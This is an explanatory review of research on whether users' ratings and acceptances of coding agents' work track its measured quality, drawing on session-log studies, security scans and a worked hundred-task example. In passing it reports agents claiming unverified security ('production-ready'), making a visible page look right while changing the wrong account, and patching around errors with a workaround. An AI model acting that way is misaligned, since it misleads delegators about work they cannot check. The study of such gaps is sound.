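# How well users' impressions of AI agents' work predict its real quality

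## What would it mean for an impression to predict quality?

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes program code over many steps with little supervision. A person, here called the delegator, describes the software they want in ordinary language, the agent builds it, and the delegator decides whether to keep it. An impression is the delegator's own judgement of the work, such as a score, a decision to accept it or a remark that it looks fine. Impressions matter because delegators often have little else to go on. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about their use of AI in programming. Of these, 73.3% checked generated code by running it and looking at the output, 26.7% used unit tests (small automatic checks of single parts), and 25% read every line before running it.

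*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It classifies tasks partly by verifiability, meaning how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome. Mathematical proofs are easy to verify, while open-ended research is hard. Software is hard to place on this scale because anyone can check some properties of a program in a minute, while others take a specialist days.

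### One task from request to acceptance

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for programming in which the human hardly looks at the code. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, reproduces the original post, in which Karpathy says he accepts every change, no longer reads the diffs (the listings of which lines have changed), and pastes error messages back to the model without comment. Willison, a programmer who writes about these tools, therefore reserves the term for building software without reviewing what the model wrote. Usage has since loosened. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 sources and needed two definitions. The broad one covers any work in which a person states intent in natural language and a model writes and revises the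 code. The strict one, which is the useful one for a study of impressions, adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly on how the program behaves.

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club, who does not program, asks a coding agent for a web page where members can book a court. The agent drafts a plan, writes the files, sets up a database, runs the page, fixes two of its own errors and reports that everything works. The secretary opens the page, books a court for Tuesday at six and sees the booking appear in the calendar. The dates show the month first, so the secretary asks for the day first, and the agent makes the change within a minute. The secretary tries the page once more and sends the link to the members.

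Siddeeq and colleagues describe the same sequence as a loop of intent, generation, evaluation and refinement, which runs until the result meets the goal. Each new turn responds to something the delegator noticed. In a hypothetical example from *Vibe Coding* (Bamil, 2025), a developer asks for a to-do list for children, runs it, finds that it works but feels generic, and asks for a cartoon mascot and more emoji. The correction concerns only the app's look and tone. The delegator can't ask for a fix to a mistake that never shows on the screen, so the mistake can remain after many turns of the loop.

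### What shows and what stays hidden

The secretary could judge by the screen, the main function and the agent's report, of which the report is the weakest evidence. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), safe delegation requires a series of steps to go right between the request and the final state of the world, and an agent's fluent explanation does not verify any of them. The screen can also mislead, since an agent working on a website may make the visible page look right while modifying the wrong account. Asking the agent to grade itself does not help much either, because it repeats its own errors when it judges the work. A check is independent when it does not share errors with the agent that did the work or with the delegator's own impression.

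By trying the booking page, the secretary saw only part of what the agent had built. Two members might click on the same free hour within the same second, which the secretary could not have reproduced alone. The page shows each member only their own bookings, but the server may send anybody's name and telephone number to a visitor who changes one digit in the web address. That would be a vulnerability, a defect that lets someone read, change or disrupt what they should not. The agent may also have written the club's opening hours into five different files. The page would still work today, but when the committee extends the summer hours, whoever makes the change might update only four of them. Programmers call this poor maintainability, meaning that the code is hard to understand, correct and extend.

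A double booking or a leaked address is a hidden defect, meaning a fault that does not show when the delegator tries the product in the ordinary way. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) describes such software as "demo-complete" but "engineering-incomplete", with its assumptions about security, data protection and later change left implicit.

Structural faults are the hardest kind to picture for someone who has never read code, but *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) describes a real one. Doernenburg, a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had agents add a feature to CCMenu, a small Mac application that displays the status of automated software builds. Some of its requests carry an access token (a password-like string) and some do not, and the programming language has a standard way to mark such a value as optional. The agent, Windsurf running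 the model Sonnet 3.5, marked the token as compulsory. When that later caused an error, the agent left the mark in place and passed an empty string wherever there was no token. The program then compiled and more or less worked, but every later programmer would have to discover that an empty string meant "no token". The workaround also had to be repeated everywhere the affected functions were used, when the proper fix was to add a single question mark to each function's declaration. Doernenburg calls the exercise an anecdote, not a study. A second attempt with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5 went better but still did not produce high-quality code, and newer models have since replaced both. The case does show that working code can make a codebase worse in a way that only an experienced reader notices.

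### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which a buyer can inspect before purchase, from experience goods, whose qualities appear only in use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose qualities are expensive to judge even after purchase. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Its prime examples of credence goods include software provision, repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city.

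Software as a whole doesn't fit well into any of the three categories, but its attributes can be classified separately. *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) applies the concepts of search and experience to attributes in this way, instead of to whole goods. The layout of the booking page is a search quality, and so is whether a booking goes through, because the secretary can check both before accepting the page. Speed on a busy Saturday and the handling of simultaneous clicks are experience qualities, because a few weeks of use will bring complaints if either is bad. The access rules are a credence quality. Nothing on the page changes if a stranger copies the membership list, so the page could have been open to anyone for a year without a known break-in. Code structure is also a credence quality, at least until someone tries to change the program, and even then a non-programmer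 learns only that the change was slow or broke something else.

Whether something is a search, experience or credence quality depends partly on who is judging it. A patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, and a customer who can make the diagnosis may have no credence problem. For a programmer, code structure is close to a search quality, but only if the programmer reads the code. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits with some discomfort to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for production software and after 25 years of experience. Willison now trusts a program that somebody has used every day for two weeks more than one with good documentation and tests. Two weeks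 of use is a sensible test of experience qualities, but it reveals very little about credence qualities.

The literature uses "credence good" in two senses, and both apply to software. In the first, which Dulleck and colleagues adopt, buyers do not know what they need but can observe whether the result serves them. A driver who gets a new engine when an adjustment would have been enough notices only that the car runs. Doernenburg's agent similarly proposed a cache (a store of ready-made answers) that the application did not need. In the second sense, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. Someone who buys dolphin-friendly tuna, for example, cannot see how it was caught, and the secretary who asks for a page that keeps members' data private cannot see whether it does.

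Models of credence goods assume an expert seller who knows the truth and may be tempted to cheat, which fits AI agents poorly. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) objected to using such models for computer security because sellers are as ill-informed as buyers. A coding agent that says a page is secure may likewise have missed the flaw itself. This matters because the economists' remedies work on incentives. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for insufficient quality had a crucial effect, while letting buyers verify which quality they had received had at best a minor one. Liability disciplines a mechanic, but its effect is less clear on an agent that, as Willison remarks of Claude Code, has no professional reputation and cannot take accountability. Poor security can also arise without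 any cheating. Anderson and Moore observe that most users cannot tell good security from bad, so developers earn nothing for strengthening their code.

### Ratings, acceptances and measured outcomes

Two kinds of impression, ratings and acceptances, are easy to confuse with each other and with quality. A rating is a judgement on a scale, such as four stars or "very satisfied". An acceptance is an act, such as the secretary sending out the link or a software team merging a pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review). Acceptance depends on deadlines and alternatives as well as on the work, so it can differ from the rating. The secretary might think the page mediocre but accept it because the season opens on Saturday, or admire it but drop it because the club has bought a commercial system.

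A measured outcome is obtained without using the delegator's impression. Examples are the results of a test suite (automatic checks that run the code and compare its behaviour with what is expected), a specialist's review, a count of vulnerabilities, and a record of later repairs. The question of whether impressions predict quality is about how the delegator's ratings, or decisions to accept the work, relate to such outcomes.

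The share of users who have ever accepted faulty work doesn't measure how well their impressions predict quality. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* reports that 99.1% of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug, and 78.5% said this had happened more than once or twice. Acceptance was therefore an imperfect sign of sound code for nearly all of them, but the survey doesn't show how often it was wrong, because it counted people rather than pieces of work. Someone who accepted three bad changes in a thousand and someone who accepted three hundred would both be in the 99.1%.

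Researchers usually summarize such a relation with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. The same survey found a correlation of −0.68 between reading code carefully and accepting it because it "looks right", and one of −0.53 between careful reading and how often accepted code later proved buggy. Both correlations rely on respondents' own reports of their habits and recollections, whereas a correlation between impression and quality needs a measured outcome for one of the two quantities.

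### A worked example with a hundred tasks

Two more quantities are necessary. The base rate is the share of all work that is defective before anyone judges it. The false approval rate is the share of defective work that the delegator accepts; a false approval is the acceptance of work with a serious defect. The following numbers are invented. An agent completes 100 tasks, and 30 of the results contain a serious hidden defect, so the base rate is 30%. The delegator approves 95% of the sound results and 80% of the defective ones. (The half tasks in the table are averages.)

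| | Sound | Defective | Total | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 66.5 | 24 | 90.5 | 26.5% |
| Rejected | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 63% |
| All work | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |

The false approval rate is 24 out of 30, or 80%. The share of approved work that is defective is 24 out of 90.5, or 26.5%. People often confuse the two, and the second sounds much more reassuring. The second is also the one that matters to a delegator about to rely on approved work, and the relevant comparison is with the 30% base rate before any judgement. Trying out and looking over the work lowered the defect rate among approved work by only 3.5 percentage points. Of the rejected work, 63% is defective, more than twice the base rate.

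For two yes-or-no quantities the correlation comes straight from the four cells. Multiply the two cells where verdict and quality agree, subtract the product of the two where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

(66.5 × 6 − 24 × 3.5) / √(90.5 × 9.5 × 70 × 30) = 315 / 1,344 ≈ 0.23

A correlation of 0.23 is weak but well above zero, so a researcher could truthfully report that approval predicts quality. But the correlation does not show an asymmetry that matters more than its size. The delegator rejects 20% of defective results and 5% of sound ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds of a defect by four. An approval multiplies those odds by only 0.84, because the delegator approves 80% of defective results and 95% of sound ones. Complaints from this delegator are very informative, but approvals add hardly any information because the delegator approves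 nearly everything. Complaints are also scarce, and 24 of the 30 defects produce none. The delegator judges 72.5 of 100 results correctly, against 70 for someone who approves everything unseen. Further checks can lower the 26.5% defect rate among approved results only by catching defects that the delegator misses.

Correlations from different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend on how common defects are as well as on the judge's skill. Suppose the same delegator, who still approves 95% of sound work and 80% of defective work, uses a better agent that leaves a hidden defect in only 5 tasks of 100. Approved work is now 4.2% defective and rejected work 17%. The correlation falls to 0.14, although the delegator is just as good at telling sound work from defective work. A low correlation may therefore mean that the judgement was poor or that there was little bad work to find.

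Knowing the base rate of defects is also different from being able to tell good work from bad. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) found that users at every level of experience recognise that AI-generated code can look right and conceal deeper problems, but their ability to evaluate those problems appears to vary with experience. A delegator could know that 30 results in 100 are defective and have no idea which. The general estimate is mainly useful for deciding whether to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for the match between trust and true capability. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker whose belief about the AI's success rate may be wrong. A worker who overestimates the rate delegates too much, and quality drops in a wider range of cases. A worker who underestimates it does more by hand, which dampens both gains and losses.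 Once the AI has produced the work, an accurate average no longer helps, because the delegator has to judge that particular piece.

### Why quality has no single measure

The worked example assumed that each result is either defective or sound, but real software does not come labelled that way. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard 25010, divides product quality into nine characteristics, including functional suitability, performance efficiency, security and maintainability. A program can do well on one and badly on another. The standard defines functional correctness as accurate results when intended users use the product, so a page can be functionally correct and still be vulnerable to intruders, who are not intended users. User satisfaction is not one of the nine characteristics. It belongs to a separate standard on "quality in use", which concerns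 what happens when particular people use the product in a particular setting.

The essay *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?* separates external quality, which users can perceive, from internal quality, such as architecture, which they cannot. In 1996, Barbara Kitchenham and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger described five views of software quality, drawn from David Garvin's work on quality in general; Pipitone's *Paper* (2009) summarises their article. One view holds that people can recognise quality but never precisely define it. The user view looks at how well the software suits its users' needs. Clemson University's teaching page *Quality* summarises the other three as conformance to specification, inherent product qualities, and what a buyer is willing to pay. A user's impression is an early judgment from the user view. The common measurements take other views, and each misses some aspects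 of quality.

A test suite measures whether software meets its specification on the inputs the suite's author thought of. It is easy to repeat and gives the same result every time, unlike any human judge. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* regards such deterministic checks as strongest for structured things, like a database field, and notes that a goal such as making a document accurate cannot generally be reduced to one test. If nobody wrote a test for two simultaneous clicks, the booking page passes even if it mishandles them. It also passes with its opening hours repeated in five files, because tests check behaviour and the page behaves correctly.

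An expert who reads the code would probably object to the five files immediately. Expert review covers structure, needless complexity and unwritten requirements, and it takes hours of skilled work. Reviewers also disagree about which problems are serious, and a person reading code can easily overlook a fault that appears only when two things happen together. A security audit is narrower and examines what someone who means harm could do with the page. The auditor might find the changeable digit in the web address within minutes and have no opinion on the file structure. A clean audit means only that this auditor found none of the weaknesses they looked for.

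So the example could have had 10 or 50 defective tasks instead of 30 under another standard, with the same work and the same delegator, and the correlation would have changed too. Later repairs are evidence of problems that somebody actually met, but they are also a flawed measure of quality. They arrive months after the decision to accept, and they include changes of mind as well as corrections. They also exist only where someone noticed a fault and cared enough to fix it, so a defective booking page that the club abandons in June would have no repairs on record.

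## How closely do users' ratings follow what the agent achieved?

Ratings of coding agents are easy to collect, because a company can put a star rating under every finished task. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, did this on a website built around OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, and gathered more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 users. They asked users to rate the agent's performance out of five after each stretch of work, which ran from the user's command to the moment the agent stopped. If a user rated several stretches in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings.

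Users are asked to rate the work as soon as the agent says it is finished, so their ratings mainly reflect qualities they can see at once. A sample screen in the paper shows the rating stars directly below an agent's announcement that a login system is "production-ready with proper security measures". At that point the user may have logged in only once.

### Stars and pushed code

Users rated 1,747 sessions, with a mean rating of 4.07. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with the commits and pushes in the session logs. A commit records a set of changes in a project's history, and a push uploads those changes to the project's shared copy. Ratings had a correlation of 0.117 with pushes and 0.101 with commits.

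The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Pushes therefore account for about 1.4% of the variance in ratings (0.117² ≈ 0.014) and commits for about 1.0% (0.101² ≈ 0.010). The correlation between pushes and ratings is small but probably not due to chance, since with 1,747 sessions its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.16. Agents pushed code in about half of the sessions in the paper's model comparisons. At that frequency, a correlation of 0.117 means that sessions with a push were rated about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, on average, than sessions without one.

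The link between ratings and pushes is small partly because the ratings, which average 4.07 out of 5, cluster near the top of the scale and leave little variation to explain. Good sessions also don't always end in a push, since someone who asks the agent to explain a piece of code can be delighted without one.

But even a much higher correlation would not have shown that ratings follow quality. Pushing code means the user has accepted it, and users generally want to keep work they like. The tennis club's secretary, pleased with the booking page, would give five stars and tell the agent to push the code, and this would raise the correlation even though the page has a flaw that exposes members' telephone numbers.

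Chen and colleagues also trained models to predict the star ratings from 15 features of a session: the tone and number of the user's messages, the kind of task, seven signs of trouble such as unfinished work or too little testing, and five operations in the version-control program git. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the actual ratings, so they explained about 8% of the variance. This still doesn't compare ratings with quality, because a language model identified the signs of trouble from the user's messages, and faults the user never noticed could not be counted.

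### Nineteen sessions in twenty had no rating

Only about 5% of the sessions received any stars, and only 12.75% of users rated more than one session. With so few ratings, the mean of 4.07 is by itself weak evidence about the quality of all the sessions. If every unrated session had deserved one star, the overall mean would be 0.05 × 4.07 + 0.95 × 1 ≈ 1.15, and if every one had deserved five stars, it would be about 4.95. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires some idea of why people leave ratings.

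The researchers compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features and found that most differences were negligible. The exception was the number of messages, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.32. This means that, ignoring ties, a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time. The ratings therefore come disproportionately from people who stayed with the task. Those who left after two messages contribute very little to the average, and one cannot tell from the logs whether they left because the agent had finished at once or because it was hopeless.

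This matters for the paper's own method, called PULSE, which uses the unrated sessions to get more precise comparisons between versions of an agent. It estimates the mean satisfaction with one version as

mean rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

where the predictions come from the model just described and λ is a weight that depends on how well they follow the ratings. If the unrated sessions look less promising than the rated ones, the formula lowers the estimate. The gain in precision is large, with confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. In a comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor Claude Sonnet 4, the plain ratings favoured the newer model by 3.9%, with an interval from −4.0% to 11.8%. The combined method gave 5.0%, with an interval from 2.0% to 8.1%.

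The correction works even with a poor prediction model, but it assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. The gap in message counts suggests that this isn't quite true. If dissatisfied people tend to close the page without rating, the model learns how sessions relate to stars only from those who stayed, which can skew the estimate even when the interval around it is narrower.

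A second comparison in the paper shows that a drop in complaints can be misleading. When OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4, signs in users' messages that the agent had misunderstood them fell from 28% of sessions to 18%, and signs of unfinished work fell from 46% to 35%. But satisfaction was also about 7% lower, users sent 13.5 messages per session instead of 19.2, and the share of sessions with a push dropped from 61% to 45%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people gave up sooner. That fits the figures, although an agent that needed less conversation would also have produced shorter sessions.

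Ordinary chat logs give similar evidence. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations that people held with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. It found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Users may still have noticed these "invisible" failures, since the largest category consists of people who simply stopped chatting. In conversations with more than one exchange, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 questions from the old single-exchange conversations. Failures were much rarer. Most were still invisible, but that was close to inevitable because no real user read the new answers.

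Whether a failure draws a complaint also depends on the user's skill in working with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) applied the same labels to users with different levels of skill and found that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent, compared with 22.1% among the highly fluent. Fluent users had more failures overall because they pushed back, which exposed more of them. If a company measured quality by complaints, it would therefore conclude that it served its most skilled customers worst.

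### Ratings against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the results, usually a test suite. Chen and colleagues sorted the OpenHands sessions into seven task types and matched each type with a benchmark of similar work. For each type, they computed how much higher users rated one model in a pair than the other, and how much higher that model scored on the benchmark. If users reward what benchmarks measure, these two differences should rise and fall together across the seven types.

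The correlation was 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5, it was −0.18 in the table, although the text also gives −0.11. GPT-5 did better on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 in four of the seven task types. Benchmark scores and user ratings differed most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0% higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

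With only seven data points, both coefficients are very uncertain. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.18 to 0.94 for the coefficient of 0.66, and about −0.82 to 0.66 for the coefficient of −0.18. The intervals overlap for most of their length, so the data are compatible with the same underlying relation for both pairs, and with no relation for either. The coefficients also look unreliable, because recomputing them from the table's printed rows gives about 0.63 for the first pair and about +0.30 for the second, which changes the sign of the result the paper emphasises.

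The comparison is also limited because each rating difference is an estimate from a fraction of 1,747 sessions. The benchmark tasks resemble the users' tasks but are not the same, and a correlation between averages of task types does not show whether a person can tell a good result from a bad one. All three models date from 2025, and several newer generations have since replaced them. Still, the comparison gives a reason not to assume that a gain on a benchmark will please users. It cannot show whether users' ratings or benchmark scores were the better measure of quality, because users may have been responding to things that benchmarks leave out, such as whether the agent asked before making large changes.

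### What developers did with the code

Developers' actions also give evidence of what they thought of the work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects, collected between January and September 2026. The developers had installed a tool, made by the company Entire, that logs sessions and records whether a person or the agent wrote each committed line. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. The sample overrepresents early adopters who work in public, and 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

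The developers did not rate the work, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, give each session a success score from 0 to 100. They gave it the conversation, a summary of the agent's actions and any information about commits, and instructed it to consider whether the agent met the user's goals, how the session ended, how efficiently the agent worked, whether the code seemed correct on the available evidence, and how the user experienced the exchange. Thanks from the user raised the score and frustration lowered it, so the score partly reflects the user's impression as the model inferred it. A session with a grateful user and an undetected security hole could easily have scored above 90.

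On this scale, 87.5% of sessions scored 50 or more, and the mean was 73.2. To check the scores, two of the researchers independently rated 90 sessions. Their rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but their agreement on the actual scores was only 0.50, where 1 means identical scores. The language model's agreement with the final human scores was 0.60. Baumann and colleagues recommend the scores mainly for finding sessions that went badly. The scores seem too rough to separate a good session from a very good one.

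Here too the unhappiest users may be missing, because the tool never publishes the log if a developer throws away everything the agent did. Nobody knows what share of sessions are abandoned this way, but Baumann and colleagues calculated how they would change the mean if each deserved a score of zero. The mean would fall to 65.9 if they made up 10% of all sessions, and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

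In recorded Claude Code sessions, about 46% of developers' prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Including outright interruptions raises the figure to 50.2%. A smaller language model classified the prompts, and it agreed with human labels on whether a prompt was an objection in 79 of 100 test cases. Most sessions also scored as successes, so an objection partway through is usually closer to steering than to a final verdict. Work on the visible interface drew objections at one of the highest rates, 74%. This may be because agents are worse at layout, but mistakes there are also easy for anyone to see.

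The table compares three ways of working. In human-only sessions, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explanations. In collaborative sessions, both the person and the agent contributed. Baumann and colleagues call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines.

| | Human-only | Collaborative | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
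| Share of sessions | 25.0% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | – | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent's lines that the user deleted | – | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed per 1,000 lines | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Across both modes, 59.4% of all lines agents produced reached a commit, up from 44.3% in the first release of the data in April 2026. Better models may explain some of the rise, but the set of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed between the two releases. The figures for kept code cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits.

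Vibe coders kept 9.1 percentage points more of the agent's output than collaborative users. About 5 of those points come from users deleting fewer of the agent's lines, and about 3 from the agent rewriting less of its own work. The agent typically rewrites its work after a user objects. Baumann and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The output in these sessions may have been closer to what users wanted, perhaps because people hand over entire tasks when they expect the agent to do them well. Or the users may have examined the output less.

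Vibe coders objected in conversation about as often as everyone else, so they were not passive. But they removed less code, as one would expect of people who judge a program by running it. However, the study defines vibe coding by who wrote the code, not by whether anyone read it, so an engineer who dictates every change and reads every result counts as a vibe coder. The most common type of user in these sessions, at 36.7%, was what the study calls an "expert nitpicker". If the sample contained only people who don't read code, the share of code kept might be higher still.

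### The security of the code they kept

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it, on the project before and after each commit and counted the new warnings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, roughly 3.8 times the rate for code in human-only sessions and 3.2 times the rate for collaborative code. Commits also removed old vulnerabilities. After subtracting those, the relative gap is wider, at 0.39 per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits against 0.08 for human-only sessions.

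Users kept the most agent code when vibe coding, which also had the most flagged flaws per line. If users decided what to keep based on security, the opposite pattern would be more likely. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares whole groups of sessions that differ in more than how closely users checked the code. For example, people may choose vibe coding for new web applications, which offer more openings for attack than a mature library, and the published rates are not adjusted for project type.

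The warning count has its own weakness, because a single rule produced 33% of the warnings. That rule flags automated build scripts that refer to outside components by a movable label, which would let a component's owner later substitute different code. This is a real risk, but a milder one than a database open to strangers. If the rule accounted for a third of the warnings in vibe-coded commits and none in human-only ones, the ratio without it would still be about 2.6. If its share in vibe-coded commits were much higher, the gap could shrink further. Another 13% of the warnings came from a rule about how JavaScript programs assemble file paths, and the rest included well-known, serious vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands through an input field.

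Other field data show a difference in the opposite direction. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five autonomous coding agents with human programmers in real repositories and found that the agents, taken together, introduced fewer "security smells", patterns that often signal a weakness. It also found large differences between vendors. The two studies used different samples and counts, so neither refutes the other. The ratio of 3.8 is best read as a result about developers who chose to publish their sessions in 2026, not about agent-written code in general.

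### Studies that come close to measuring both

As of early December 2026, no published study of coding agents appears to have obtained both a user's rating and an independent quality audit of the same piece of work. Chen and colleagues had users' ratings but no inspection of the code, while Baumann and colleagues had the code and a security scan but no ratings.

The cost of auditing may be part of the reason. A study needs about 146 pieces of work, each with a user rating and an expert review, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.23, the value in the earlier worked example. It needs about 780 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

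Outside programming, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play airline or shop customers and deal with an AI agent, across 165 tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Afterwards, each person judged whether the agent had completed the task and rated the exchange on six further points, such as efficiency and willingness to use the agent again. A program separately checked whether the company's database had ended up in exactly the right state. Zhou and colleagues describe this automatic result as "largely orthogonal" to the quality people perceived, meaning that one was a poor predictor of the other.

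That is the most direct evidence available, and it has two plausible readings. The customers could not see the database, so they might have rated a friendly agent highly even if it changed the wrong booking. But the automatic check is also crude, since it gives only a pass or fail, can reject a valid alternative solution, and does not distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. Later audits of τ-bench found errors in some tasks and in the scoring. The participants were also playing a role, and might have checked more carefully if the flight had been their own.

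*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for programming. It rebuilt 109 tasks from real sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat, and measured how correct the final code was and how many corrections the user had to make. Stronger agents generally produced more correct code and needed fewer corrections. However, the user was a language model that had been told what the original person wanted and when that person had stepped in. After every turn, it also received a summary of the agent's activity and of the changed lines, so it saw more than someone who only runs the program. The result shows that corrections from a well-informed user can follow quality when the agents differ a lot.

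Several other projects cover only one half of the comparison, either users' ratings or the quality of the agent's work. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) has developers rate their satisfaction with an agent's run from one to five and say separately whether they would accept the output as it is. Every run in the set completed its task, so the ratings can reflect differences in maintainability or wasted time but not in whether the task was done. In *PersonaCodeBench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) test whether agents meet the particular needs of simulated users, such as a shop owner who cannot install software, and caution that human satisfaction would need separate validation. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) apply expert-designed quality scores to software that agents built from real users' requests, but those users did not judge the results.

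*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) is the study closest to an ordinary workplace, but it followed only four engineers. They programmed industrial robots through two days of realistic tasks, half with a coding agent and half without. The agent was Claude Code running a freely downloadable model, GPT-OSS 120B, on the company's own server. The team lead graded the solutions, knowing which ones had involved the agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, solutions made with the agent averaged 1.7 for functionality on the first day, against 2.3 without it, and 1.8 against 2.3 on the second. The engineers' general opinion of the agent was also unfavorable. Their agreement that it led to better results fell from 2.5 out of 5 beforehand to 1.67 after the second day, when one of the four was absent.

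These specialists had at least seven years of experience and could watch the simulated robot move, so they had a good basis for their impressions. Even so, their ratings did not match the results on one first-day task. The engineers found it easier to extend an existing program with the agent than without it, yet both solutions made with the agent failed all three of the team lead's criteria, while both made by hand met them. The engineers were asked about difficulty and about the agent in general, but never about the quality of a particular solution. Despite their low opinion of the results, the three engineers remaining after the second day still rated their wish to use AI in their work at 4.33 out of 5.

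## Do people notice when an agent serves them worse?

Users can tell that an agent has served them badly if something is visibly wrong, or if they know what a better agent would have delivered. Few know that, because they give each task to a single agent. A better agent might have built the tennis club a booking page that loads twice as fast or sends members a reminder, but the secretary saw only one page and doesn't know what the club is missing.

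People can value the same thing differently when they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to the figures on the website Read the Sequences, people who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller or $20 for the larger, while people who saw both offered $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger. A torn cover is obviously bad, but 20,000 entries means little to someone who doesn't know how many such a book usually has. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues explain such reversals by the "evaluability" of attributes, meaning how easily people can judge whether a given value is good. Hsee (1998) concluded that people who judge a thing alone often go by what is easy to evaluate rather than what is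 important.

Comparing a second booking page with the first would therefore help the secretary judge speed or convenience but not the access rules, because a page that leaks telephone numbers looks the same as one that doesn't.

Researchers can get the comparison that a delegator lacks by having the same person hand over the same task twice and randomly choosing which time the stronger agent does it. A tendency to rate generously then affects both ratings equally, and the researchers know which result was worse and by how much. Averages over many users, such as those PULSE estimates, can show that people are more satisfied with one version of an agent, but not whether anyone could tell the two versions' work apart.

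### Four markets for the same goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes close to this design, although its agents traded second-hand goods instead of writing code. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell personal belongings for them. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting anyone.

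Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew that the models differed. Participants exchanged the actual goods for only one of the all-Opus markets, in which agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

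The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Completed deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
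| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, with 4 as fair) | 4.05 against 4.06 | – |

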